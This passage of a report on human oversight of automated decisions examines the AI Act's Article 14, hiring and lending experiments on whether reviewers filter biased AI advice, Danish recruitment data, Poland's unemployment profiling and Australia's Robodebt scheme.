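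Singling out automation bias could make overseers too distrustful of AI. A provider worried about liability for automation bias has a reason to encourage overseers to doubt the system, for instance by warning them often that it may be wrong, and they would then reject more correct outputs too. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted these extra errors to keep decisions in human hands, but it is little comfort to an affected patient or loan applicant that a human made the error. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer standards to refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction as a whole, including algorithm aversion.

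### Features or results

There is a good case for leaving Article 14 general. A stop button is vital for a robot but almost useless for a credit score that has already reached the bank. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that fixed measures for every use would miss important parts of the context. Research on automation bias is also unsettled, and a technical standard is easier to revise than an EU regulation. General wording can still be enforced. The Amsterdam court relied only on the idea of meaningful involvement when it found Uber's evidence insufficient.

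But Uber had produced hardly any evidence. Generality becomes a problem when an organisation has many training certificates and screenshots, and an inspector must decide whether its oversight works. The exam software shows the gap between the features an inspector can look for and the results they could measure.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Instructions list known weaknesses | Share of invigilators who notice a deliberately introduced fault |
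| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Warning on screen, training record | Share of known false flags that invigilators accept |
| (c) Interpret outputs | Explanation beside each score | Share who can say what a score means |
| (d) Override | Working button, written authority | Detection rate and false override rate |
| (e) Intervene or stop | Stop function | Time from fault to safe halt in a drill |

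Features are easy to check, and a provider can supply them before the first sale. They also give the deployer a clear list of tasks. However, results come much closer to what Article 14 means by "effectively". The report by Langer and colleagues lists several results that researchers could use, including how reliably overseers detect and override wrong outputs and how the whole arrangement performs over the long term.

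Measuring how often overseers catch errors takes more data than a lawmaker might expect. If a system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, an audit of 1,000 decisions will contain about ten errors. If the overseer caught four of them, the observed detection rate would be 40 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. In an audit of 10,000 decisions where the overseer caught 40 of 100 errors, the range would narrow to roughly 30 to 50 percent. Few deployers can establish the right answer in 10,000 cases. Planting known errors among the outputs would require far fewer cases, though overseers who expect a test may be more careful than usual.

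A workable standard would probably need both kinds of evidence. Inspectors could require the features everywhere, and measured results where a system is heavily used and the right answer eventually becomes known. Laux and Ruschemeier think that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the gold standard, but doubt that the EU is willing to require such costly testing. As a cheaper alternative, they offer a checklist based on current research and verified by psychologists. Where the right answer never becomes known, the best available evidence may come from controlled experiments like the European Commission's on hiring and lending.

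## Hiring and lending: whether reviewers prevent discrimination

Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to help protect fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether they do. It asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose between applicants. Some of the professionals received recommendations from an AI system that took gender and nationality into account. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were as likely to follow this system as one designed to be fair, and that it biased their choices in the same direction as its own.

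### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The researchers first recruited applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, they gave 528 people from the general population in Italy and Germany two tasks. The first stood in for work: people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the second, which stood in for a loan, each person received 100 points, worth €4.30, invested them in a project that returned 300, and decided how many of the 300 to send back to the lender. On average, people solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

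Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues used these results to train four prediction models, two for hiring and two for lending (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The "fair" model in each pair used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. Omitting gender and nationality reduced accuracy from about 92 to 85 percent in lending and from 91 to 85 percent in hiring. Omitting them also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because income can partly stand in for gender.

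In the summer of 2023, the professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. HR staff decided whom to hire and bankers whom to lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Everyone saw the six characteristics of each applicant. Those with AI also saw an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic the system treated as relevant.

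Pay depended on results, with no reward for fairness. An HR professional earned four points for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved, and a banker earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had repaid.

The researchers told users of the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair system that relying on it would avoid this. These warnings made discrimination easier to notice than it is in most workplaces.

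### What the professionals chose

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. When a man and a woman were otherwise alike, the woman had a 54.2 percent chance of being chosen, a statistically significant difference from 50 percent. An Italian had a 47.2 percent chance against an otherwise similar German, which was not significantly different from 50 percent. Bankers showed no preference by gender or nationality, but professionals in general tended to choose applicants from their own country.

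The preference for women disappeared among professionals who used the fair system. The generic system moved choices towards men and Germans. The conference paper describes a reversal into discrimination against women, but the results section of the full report finds that reversal only among male professionals. Both publications report that the generic system disadvantaged Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues show these effects in graphs without printing the estimates, so the direction of the effects is better documented than their size.

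German professionals remained biased against Italians even when they used the fair system. People who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly, and to about the same degree in all three conditions. This at least eases the worry that prejudiced people would use a neutral recommendation as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

Neither system had much influence on any single choice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. On average, they lost money by relying so little on the AI.

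| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the generic system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Fair system's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic system's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Professionals without AI did no better than chance. The systems' figures may overstate their performance, because the researchers did not test the models on separate data. But if the figures are roughly right, the discriminatory system was also the most profitable one to follow.

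### Why following both systems equally defeats the safeguard

A reviewer prevents discrimination only by treating discriminatory advice differently from sound advice. Suppose a reviewer adopts the system's choice in a share *w* of pairs and decides alone in the rest. If the system picks the woman in a share *s* of mixed pairs, and the reviewer alone would pick her in a share *h*, then women win

*w·s + (1 − w)·h*.

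Suppose for illustration that a fair system recommends the woman in 50 percent of pairs and a discriminatory one in only 20 percent, while reviewers using their own judgment pick her in 54 percent, as in the experiment. A reviewer who adopts half of all recommendations and otherwise decides independently would select the woman in 52 percent of pairs with the fair system and 37 percent with the discriminatory one. This reviewer reduces the effect of the system's bias but doesn't eliminate it. To screen out the bias, reviewers would have to adopt fewer recommendations when the system discriminates, and the experiment found no sign that they did.

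If the same reviewer adopts only a tenth of recommendations, women win 50.6 percent of pairs with the discriminatory system. The split is nearly even because a human bias towards women offsets a machine bias towards men, but an auditor who saw only the totals might credit the oversight. The two biases do not offset each other when they are in the same direction, as they were when German professionals judged Italians.

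Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement supports this conclusion, but the aversion did not protect against discrimination here, because they rejected fair advice about as readily as discriminatory advice. Their detection rate was therefore no higher than their false override rate.

A lawyer would nevertheless have considered these professionals good overseers, because they considered each case, could depart from the recommendation and often did. A court applying the SCHUFA test would probably have found that they did not "draw strongly" on the score. In the EDPS's terms, their involvement was arguably meaningful but not effective.

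One reason may be that many users saw little wrong with the generic system. Only 17 percent had rated an applicant's gender as irrelevant to their choice. Asked how often it was acceptable to choose by gender in this exercise, users gave an average answer close to "rarely", one step above "never". They also rated the two systems as equally fair, although the researchers had told them how each one worked. These results give providers reason to doubt that an on-screen warning would satisfy Article 14.

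### Whose interests the reviewer serves

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who made similar choices again while thinking aloud. They described their job as representing their employer, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A German banker asked whose perspective he was supposed to take, then said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some participants would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

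Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, but they suggest a motive that the choices alone could not reveal. Judged by Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the participants had causal power and had been told about the bias, but they lacked the fitting intention because they did not see protecting applicants as their job. An employer who wants reviewers to check discrimination has to give them that task explicitly, and probably has to stop rewarding them only for results that conflict with it.

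Participants also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends both. It adds that organisations should monitor the decisions reviewers and the AI make together for bias, since testing the AI alone would miss the reviewer's influence.

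Some of the participants' confidence came from a misunderstanding. The models took into account how an applicant's characteristics interact, for example age with education, but participants believed that only they could do this and that the AI simply added up separate scores. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation on the screen created this impression by giving each characteristic its own grade. The explanation was meant to support oversight, but it gave people a poor reason to overrule the system.

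### When reviewers follow the bias almost completely

An American experiment found much stronger influence. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. Participants completed 1,526 scenarios. In each one, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview.

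All the candidates were men, and each comparison was between White candidates and either Black, Asian or Hispanic ones. Names and membership of student or heritage associations signalled race. The researchers had a language model write the work histories, asked 40 other people to rate them, and used the histories with the most similar ratings, so qualifications gave little reason to prefer one candidate over another.

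The researchers then simulated AI recommendations. Each participant completed one scenario without recommendations, one with neutral recommendations, one with moderately biased recommendations and one with severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias copied that of real language models the researchers had tested on résumés. For high-status jobs, for example, about 84 percent of the moderately biased recommendations favoured White over Black candidates. The severely biased recommendations all favoured one group. For some participants the bias matched American stereotypes about race and status, and for others it ran against them.

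Without AI or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured either group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they followed moderate bias and were only slightly less biased than the AI when its bias was severe. Participants' experience of hiring or using AI made no difference, nor did their beliefs about race and status. Their opinion of the recommendations did matter, but some who thought them poor or unimportant could still be influenced.

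Taking an implicit association test before the screening raised the likelihood of selecting candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13 percent. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in training. The gain is modest compared with the influence of biased advice, which was up to 90 percent. It also isn't clear that people became better at recognising biased advice. Choosing more candidates who defy the stereotype counteracts a system that favours stereotypical candidates, but could add to the bias of a system that favours atypical ones.

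The 90 percent here and the 55 percent in Europe measure different things. The American candidates were about equally good by design, so reviewers could use a recommendation as a tiebreaker without ignoring much evidence. The European applicants differed visibly in education, income and interview score, and the professionals' own pay depended on their choices. Reviewers may therefore be most susceptible to biased advice when candidates are hard to tell apart, which is common near the bottom of a shortlist. Reviewers in both experiments were free to reject the advice, but its bias still affected the outcome.

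Wilson and colleagues describe this as a loss of autonomy for the reviewer, who believes the choice is their own. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, they argue that rules requiring a human in the loop do not address this loss. If they are right, the gap affects many people, because 80 percent of organisations that use AI in hiring say they reject nobody without human review, according to a survey cited by HCAMag.

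### Real recruiters in Denmark

Field data from Denmark are more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 27 months of work at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first given them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore before doing their own search. The analysis covers 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts.

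Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of available women who were selected and divided it by the share of available men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.8 means that recruiters contacted 80 women for every 100 men when equal numbers of each were available. To calculate the ratio for the system alone, they assumed that it would contact as many people from the top of its list as the recruiter actually contacted.

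| Who made the selection | Ratio of women's to men's selection rate |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiter who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter who used the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts taken from the list | 0.791 |
| – contacts found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who worked from the list contacted a more balanced group than the system would have alone, and their later searches were more balanced still. Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio also rose with effort, from 0.734 for the candidates they saw to 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers infer that closer scrutiny leads to fairer selection and that people and AI together do better than either alone.

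The evidence that recruiters improve on the system is fairly good, but the evidence for the second part of the claim is weaker. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to consult the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may differ. They do seem to, since the system's own ratio was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't use it. This difference of about 0.03 could account for much of the 0.041 by which recruiters with the list outperformed those without it. The paper's text gives the 0.041 figure as 0.063, which doesn't match its table and may belong to a different comparison.

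A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination either. Kaya and Bogers compared the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online, whatever their trade, and a recruiter who needs an electrician will mostly find men. They therefore repeated the calculation within 87 job categories, and women were still underrepresented in about 85 percent of them. But people within a category also differ in qualifications that the data do not capture.

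Unlike the participants in the two experiments, the Danish recruiters could look beyond the candidates the system offered, and their selections were most balanced when they did. A reviewer who can only choose among the candidates shown can reorder a biased list but can't add the people it left out. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender in its search results, which makes direct discrimination harder. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the system learned some of its bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation in gender balance, which suggests that the search tool and the procedure matter more than finding unusually fair-minded staff.

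### What laboratory choices can show

A major advantage of the experiments over the Danish data is that the researchers can attribute the shift in choices to the recommendations, because they randomly assigned people to conditions and knew exactly how each system was biased. An employer comparing departments with and without AI could not do that, since the departments would differ in other ways too.

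These experiments are much less informative about how large the effect is in a real personnel office. In the European experiment, "hiring" meant choosing who had solved the most sums, based on six facts, in a single sitting. There was no CV, conversation or colleague to consult, and no risk of a discrimination claim. Without AI, the applicants' characteristics and their resemblance to the person choosing explained only about 3 percent of the variation in choices. This suggests that participants were often guessing, and people who are guessing may use advice differently from people who know their field.

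Participants raised similar objections in follow-up workshops. HR staff saw little use in knowing an applicant's income, and bankers felt the same about education. Several wanted more background, but some of what they asked for was hardly neutral, such as one banker's request to know whether an applicant was married or lived in social housing. Reviewers in real recruitment have more information, which can help them correct a system but can also feed their prejudices.

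Real recruitment also continues for months, during which recruiters can learn a system's weaknesses or grow careless with it. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show which is more likely. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters learned the system's weaknesses at Jobindex, where the balance slowly improved among those who used the list. The Danish records cover real decisions over a long period, but they stop at the first contact, and Jobindex does not know whom the companies eventually hired.

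Together, the studies suggest that giving a person the final say does not reliably prevent discrimination, even when that person is an experienced professional who knows that the system discriminates. Review can still reduce discrimination when reviewers have other candidates to choose from and time to examine them.

### Why people trust a system more when a person is present

Organisations also use human review to reassure people, and it seems to work. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of the subject, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human takes part. Its sources include a review of research with workers assessed by algorithms and with outside observers. Martin and Waldman's study of legal decisions also supports this.

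Opinions differ, however, on whether people are fairer than AI. Kaya and Bogers mention one study in which applicants thought AI screening of résumés less fair than human screening, and another in which online participants who assessed hiring outcomes thought AI fairer. In a third, employees considered AI fairer and more accurate at judging their performance than the average human manager. These studies compared AI with people, so they don't directly show what adding a reviewer achieves, but they suggest that the reassurance a reviewer provides depends on what people think of the human they would otherwise face.

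In-Mind gives several reasons why people find human involvement reassuring. They assume that the reviewer will catch errors, consider their circumstances and show empathy. They also expect to be able to ask for an explanation or persuade the reviewer to change the decision, and they expect someone to be held responsible for mistakes. Even a human whose role is only symbolic can make a process feel more familiar, much as the picture of a bank card does when someone pays by phone.

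All but the last are beliefs about what the reviewer does, and the person affected can rarely check them. A rejected applicant may learn that a recruiter looked at the decision, but not how long the recruiter looked, whether the recruiter could have changed the result, or how often this recruiter follows biased advice. An organisation can therefore make its decisions more acceptable to people by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer performs too poorly to make those decisions fairer or more accurate.

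In-Mind describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI system called DocBot diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80 percent correctly. Suppose a doctor approves every DocBot diagnosis without changing any, and this assurance raises the number of patients who accept DocBot from 400 to 700 in 1,000, while the rest see a doctor instead. Wrong diagnoses fall from 160 to 130 because more patients use the more accurate diagnostician. If DocBot were right only 70 percent of the time, the same assurance would raise wrong diagnoses from 240 to 270. Oversight that changes no diagnoses can therefore do some good when the system is more accurate than doctors. But the patients' trust is unwarranted, because they would be equally reassured if the system were less accurate.

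Reviewers may be no better judges of a system's fairness than the public. The European professionals rated both systems as equally fair, so such ratings would give a company poor evidence for telling applicants that its system is fair.

### The value of having someone to speak to

Human involvement may be valuable even when it does not make decisions more accurate. A person who has lost a job opportunity or a loan may want to talk to somebody who listens and can explain what happened. In-Mind itself criticises the AI Act for concentrating on risk and neglecting such benefits. Whatever the professionals in the European study thought of the AI's analysis, they insisted that it could not replace a conversation with the candidate. They also learned things from these conversations that no form recorded, such as why somebody wanted to work for the company.

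The reply is convincing when such a conversation takes place. If a loan officer meets an applicant, hears that last year's low income was due to parental leave and can reopen the case, that is valuable even if the bank's overall error rate stays the same. But most of the reviewers described here have no contact with the people they assess. The participants in both experiments judged strangers from a few lines of data. At Jobindex, recruiters contact only the candidates they have chosen, so those they passed over have nobody to ask about the decision.

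## Welfare decisions in Poland and Australia

Someone turned down by a welfare office usually has no other office to go to, whereas a job applicant rejected by a recruiter can try another employer. It therefore matters a great deal that welfare applicants and recipients are treated as individuals and can contest the result. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to determine what help each unemployed person could apply for, and a counsellor could change its result. From 2015 to 2019, Australia reclaimed benefits using averaged income, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. For part of that time, the scheme raised debts that no official had examined.

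Both programs applied fixed rules that people had written, and neither involved machine learning. The EDPS still counts such programs as automated decision-making, and they raise the same question about whether a person can correct the result.

### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Every unemployed person in Poland had an interview based on a 24-question electronic questionnaire. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, reconstruct how it worked from ministry documents and interviews. The software answered eight questions from the person's file, including age, sex, education and disability. The counsellor answered the other sixteen by choosing from fixed lists as the person talked. An answer or combination of answers scored between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant worse job prospects. The software combined the points into two weighted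 scores, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness" to enter or return to it. It then compared the scores with fixed thresholds and proposed a profile.

| Profile | Intended for | Help the person could apply for | Longest action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Active people close to finding work | Job placement, and selected other services if justified | 180 days |
| II | People who needed support | The full range, including training, internships and subsidised work | 540 days |
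| III | People far from the labour market | Special programmes and outsourced services, which few offices ran | 720 days |

People in profile II could lose all their entitlements if they didn't cooperate. Those in profile III had no duty to look for work but also got very little help. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2 percent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020) reports that interviews, advice and information made up about 60 percent of the help that offices gave people in profile III over the five years. Internship referrals made up 0.8 percent, compared with 9.9 percent in profile II.

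By law, the profile was supposed to match help to the person's needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the labour ministry had instead used pilot data to adjust the formula so that it put about 20 percent of people in profile I, 60 in profile II and 20 in profile III. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 percent. The ministry expected this to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody had analysed statistically what people needed or how likely they were to find work.

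No one can calculate a detection rate for the counsellors, because there was no independent standard for a correct profile. A counsellor could see that a particular person would benefit from an internship, but the thresholds served to ration internships, and correcting one profile did not reduce the shortage.

### Why counsellors changed six profiles in a thousand

The program made a recommendation, and the counsellor made the final decision. Counsellors are usually reported to have changed 0.58 percent of recommendations. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, trace this figure to a letter the ministry sent to job centres in 2015. In the same letter, the ministry reported that 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, citing later research, put corrections below 4 percent,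 so 0.58 percent describes the early period and may be too low for the scheme as a whole. On either figure, counsellors accepted more than 96 percent of profiles.

Workload is part of the explanation. In 2014, each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people. The reform added an interview for each unemployed person without adding staff, and one office with staff shortages interviewed 60 to 70 people a day. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took no more than four minutes, which leaves at most 15 seconds on average for each of the sixteen questions. In that time, a counsellor learns hardly anything that could justify a different profile.

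Changing a profile also took more work than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification only when making a change, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

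The training materials portrayed unemployed people as likely to give false answers to get services. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude did not fit their answers, and advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers. Counsellors who followed this advice would have used their power partly to detect false answers rather than to protect jobseekers.

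Managers had financial reasons to favour people who would find work quickly over those who needed more help. Job centres with better employment results received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. Flaszyńska writes that poorly paid staff often saw the bonus as an extra month's salary. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he urged employees to use a legal exception to give training to motivated people in profile I, because this raised the office's success rate. He called this "picking raisins". By contrast, moving somebody from profile III to profile II would have given the office another client who might lower its results.

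These pressures suggest that automation bias is an incomplete explanation for the low override rate. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. A counsellor who accepts a profile despite thinking it is wrong has weighed the evidence and is deferring for some other reason. *How Context Matters*, a later analysis of the Polish case, argues that research has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on oversight. Training counsellors to recognise automation bias would not have changed most of these.

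### Decisions that the override rate missed

Counsellors had more influence than the override rate suggests, because they decided what to enter. The questionnaire listed 22 reasons why a person might find it hard to take up work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with this when a person was homeless. Some ticked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition" if employers were put off by the lack of an address. Others kept asking questions until the person mentioned a difficulty that was on the list. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III, whatever the program calculated.

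Conditional answers caused similar problems. Someone might be willing to commute for three hours a day if the pay were good enough, and the counsellor had to decide within seconds whether this counted as readiness. Some counsellors explained the questions in their own words, while others read them aloud or skipped those they thought they could answer themselves. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff sometimes adjusted the result to match what the unemployed person wanted.

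A counsellor who disagreed with the program could therefore often get a different profile by changing an answer, which required no written justification and didn't count as an override. This may have helped some people, but it left no reasons on file for a supervisor or court to examine, and the person being profiled couldn't see which answers the counsellor had entered. The ministry required justifications to make overrides accountable, but this gave counsellors an incentive to use their discretion where nobody could check it.

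### How the Polish scheme ended

The ministry initially refused to publish the scoring rules, arguing that people would manipulate their answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, sued and won in 2016. Flaszyńska writes that the questionnaire circulated online and that some people did manipulate their answers to get into profile III, so that the job centre would leave them alone. Many had registered mainly because unemployed status came with free health insurance.

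The Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016. He objected that people had no adequate way to appeal against a profile and that parliament had left the rules on personal data to a minister. In June 2018 the Tribunal rejected the first objection, holding that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). It accepted the second, holding that parliament could not let the minister decide by regulation how profiling worked and what data it used. The provision giving the minister this power was to lapse twelve months after the judgment was published.

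In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6 percent said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1 percent wanted the rules changed. The Supreme Audit Office found that in most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. According to AlgorithmWatch, the auditors also warned of discrimination, because the rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III.

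Parliament abolished profiling from 15 June 2019. Job centres could then offer any form of help to anyone, within their budgets. They kept the questionnaire as an optional aid, with the same algorithm for calculating the two scores. The scheme ended because of a point of data protection law that would have applied even if counsellors had reviewed every profile carefully.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

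Australia's scheme is much better known because of the harm it did. In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, pays working-age benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for much longer periods, often a whole year. The Robodebt program compared the tax office's figures with the earnings people had reported to Centrelink. If the two did not match, the person received a letter asking them to confirm or correct the information. If they didn't respond, or couldn't supply details, the program recalculated their benefit as if they had earned the tax office's total in equal amounts across the fortnights they were employed.

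This works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work. For example, a casual worker might be employed by one company all year. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no shifts or earnings and receives a benefit. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

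| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Alleged debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported her income correctly and received what she was entitled to. The debt arises only because averaging assigns half of her wages to months when she had no work.

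### The checks that Australia removed

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated a selection of mismatches and could contact the employer for payroll records if the recipient had none. They sometimes used averaging too, but on a far smaller scale. Under Robodebt, the department largely stopped contacting employers. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases its staff had previously handled in a year.

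In the first stage of Robodebt, from July 2015, officers processed cases by hand, although they applied income averages where recipients had not provided details. From 2016, the online system could send the letter, calculate the average and raise the debt without an official looking at the case. The Royal Commission's account of this online stage does not support the claim, sometimes made, that staff formally reviewed notices before they went out. Later versions involved staff more but still relied on averaging.

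The EDPS says a welfare program should hand a case over to a person when, for example, income records conflict with what someone has declared. Under Robodebt, a similar conflict started an automated process that ended in a debt unless the recipient stopped it.

Officials who dealt with the public could do little to help. Frontline workers told the Commission that managers had instructed them to direct people to the online portal instead of sorting out problems with them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, testified that she had warned the head of the department in 2017 about errors that staff would previously have caught, such as counting one employer's wages twice under two names. The department still had staff who could recognise a false debt, but its procedure no longer used their expertise.

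Recipients took over checking the calculation. The law required the department to establish that a debt existed, but in practice people had to disprove it by finding payslips or bank statements that were often several years old. Some of the employers had since closed. A person who had moved house might never see the letter, and if they didn't reply, the program averaged their income.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a former student, was not valid, because her average income could not show what she had earned in any particular fortnight. The department then stopped relying on averaging alone. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it said the government had unlawfully raised at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million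 from about 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, cancelled the outstanding debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that officials knew of the legal problem.

Holding individuals to account took longer. The Royal Commission referred several people to other authorities in a sealed chapter of its report. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two heads of department, had breached the code of conduct. In June that year, the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the six people referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest.

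### Whether people could reach someone and contest the result

In principle, unemployed people in Poland had better access to a decision-maker than people had under any of the hiring and lending arrangements described earlier, because each of them sat opposite an official who could change the result on the spot. But some did not know that there was a result. One man told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the counsellor had just started asking questions. He didn't know which profile he was in, or that there were three.

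The Polish interview also seemed more tailored to the individual than it was. A person could describe their life at length, but the program accepted only answers from its lists, and only one answer about why the person had registered. Robodebt took even less account of individual circumstances. What a person was owed depended on when they earned their income, and averaging removed that information. Recipients could correct this by entering fortnightly figures, but they needed records that the department had made little effort to obtain.

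The Polish minister argued before the Tribunal that people did not need an appeal because help from a job centre was voluntary and anyone could ask for a new profile at any time. The minister added that an appeal body would have had to judge a conversation that nobody had recorded. This last point is partly valid, but the ministry could have solved the problem by giving people a copy of their answers. The claim that help was voluntary is weaker, because a person who refused profiling lost their unemployed status, and with it the health insurance for which many had registered. They could challenge that loss before a higher authority and then in court, where judges could examine the profiling. Someone who cooperated and got the wrong profile could only ask for another interview, which would use the same questionnaire. Fundacja Panoptykon had recommended a right of appeal in its report on the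 scheme, which drew on data from 100 job centres.

Australians could appeal, first within the department and then to an independent tribunal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them, and the scheme continued for more than two and a half years. Meanwhile the government hired private debt collectors and withheld tax refunds. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

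Neither country met the objective of autonomy. A right of appeal wasn't enough in Australia because each person had to contest the same mistake separately. When a rule causes the error, a successful objection needs to reach someone who can change the rule before thousands of other people have paid.

### The case for consistency with few staff

Officials in both countries had real problems to solve. In 2011, fewer than 13 percent of registered unemployed people in Poland took part in any employment programme. The law gave priority to groups that together made up about 90 percent of the unemployed, so counsellors chose among them as they saw fit. Critics complained of arbitrary decisions and large differences between districts. A common questionnaire was a reasonable response, and in 2015 the ministry claimed that the questionnaire had greatly reduced the variation.

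There is good evidence that the formula was uniform, but much less evidence that the decisions were. Two offices that entered the same answers got the same profile, but counsellors differed in how they asked and explained the questions and recorded the answers. AlgorithmWatch found that in many places the computer's result effectively determined the decision, while in others it was only one part of a broader assessment. Consistency is also of limited value if the score measures the wrong thing. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska conclude in *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021) that the data were unreliable and that the ministry had misapplied the statistical model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance.

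The argument about scarce staff has more support. Counsellors saved time, mainly by seeing people in profile III less often, in some cases only twice a year. One said this left her more time for those she could help. Short, infrequent meetings probably suited both the counsellors and the people who wanted only insurance. But profile III also included people with disabilities or chronic illnesses who wanted to work, and a four-minute interview was a poor way to identify them.

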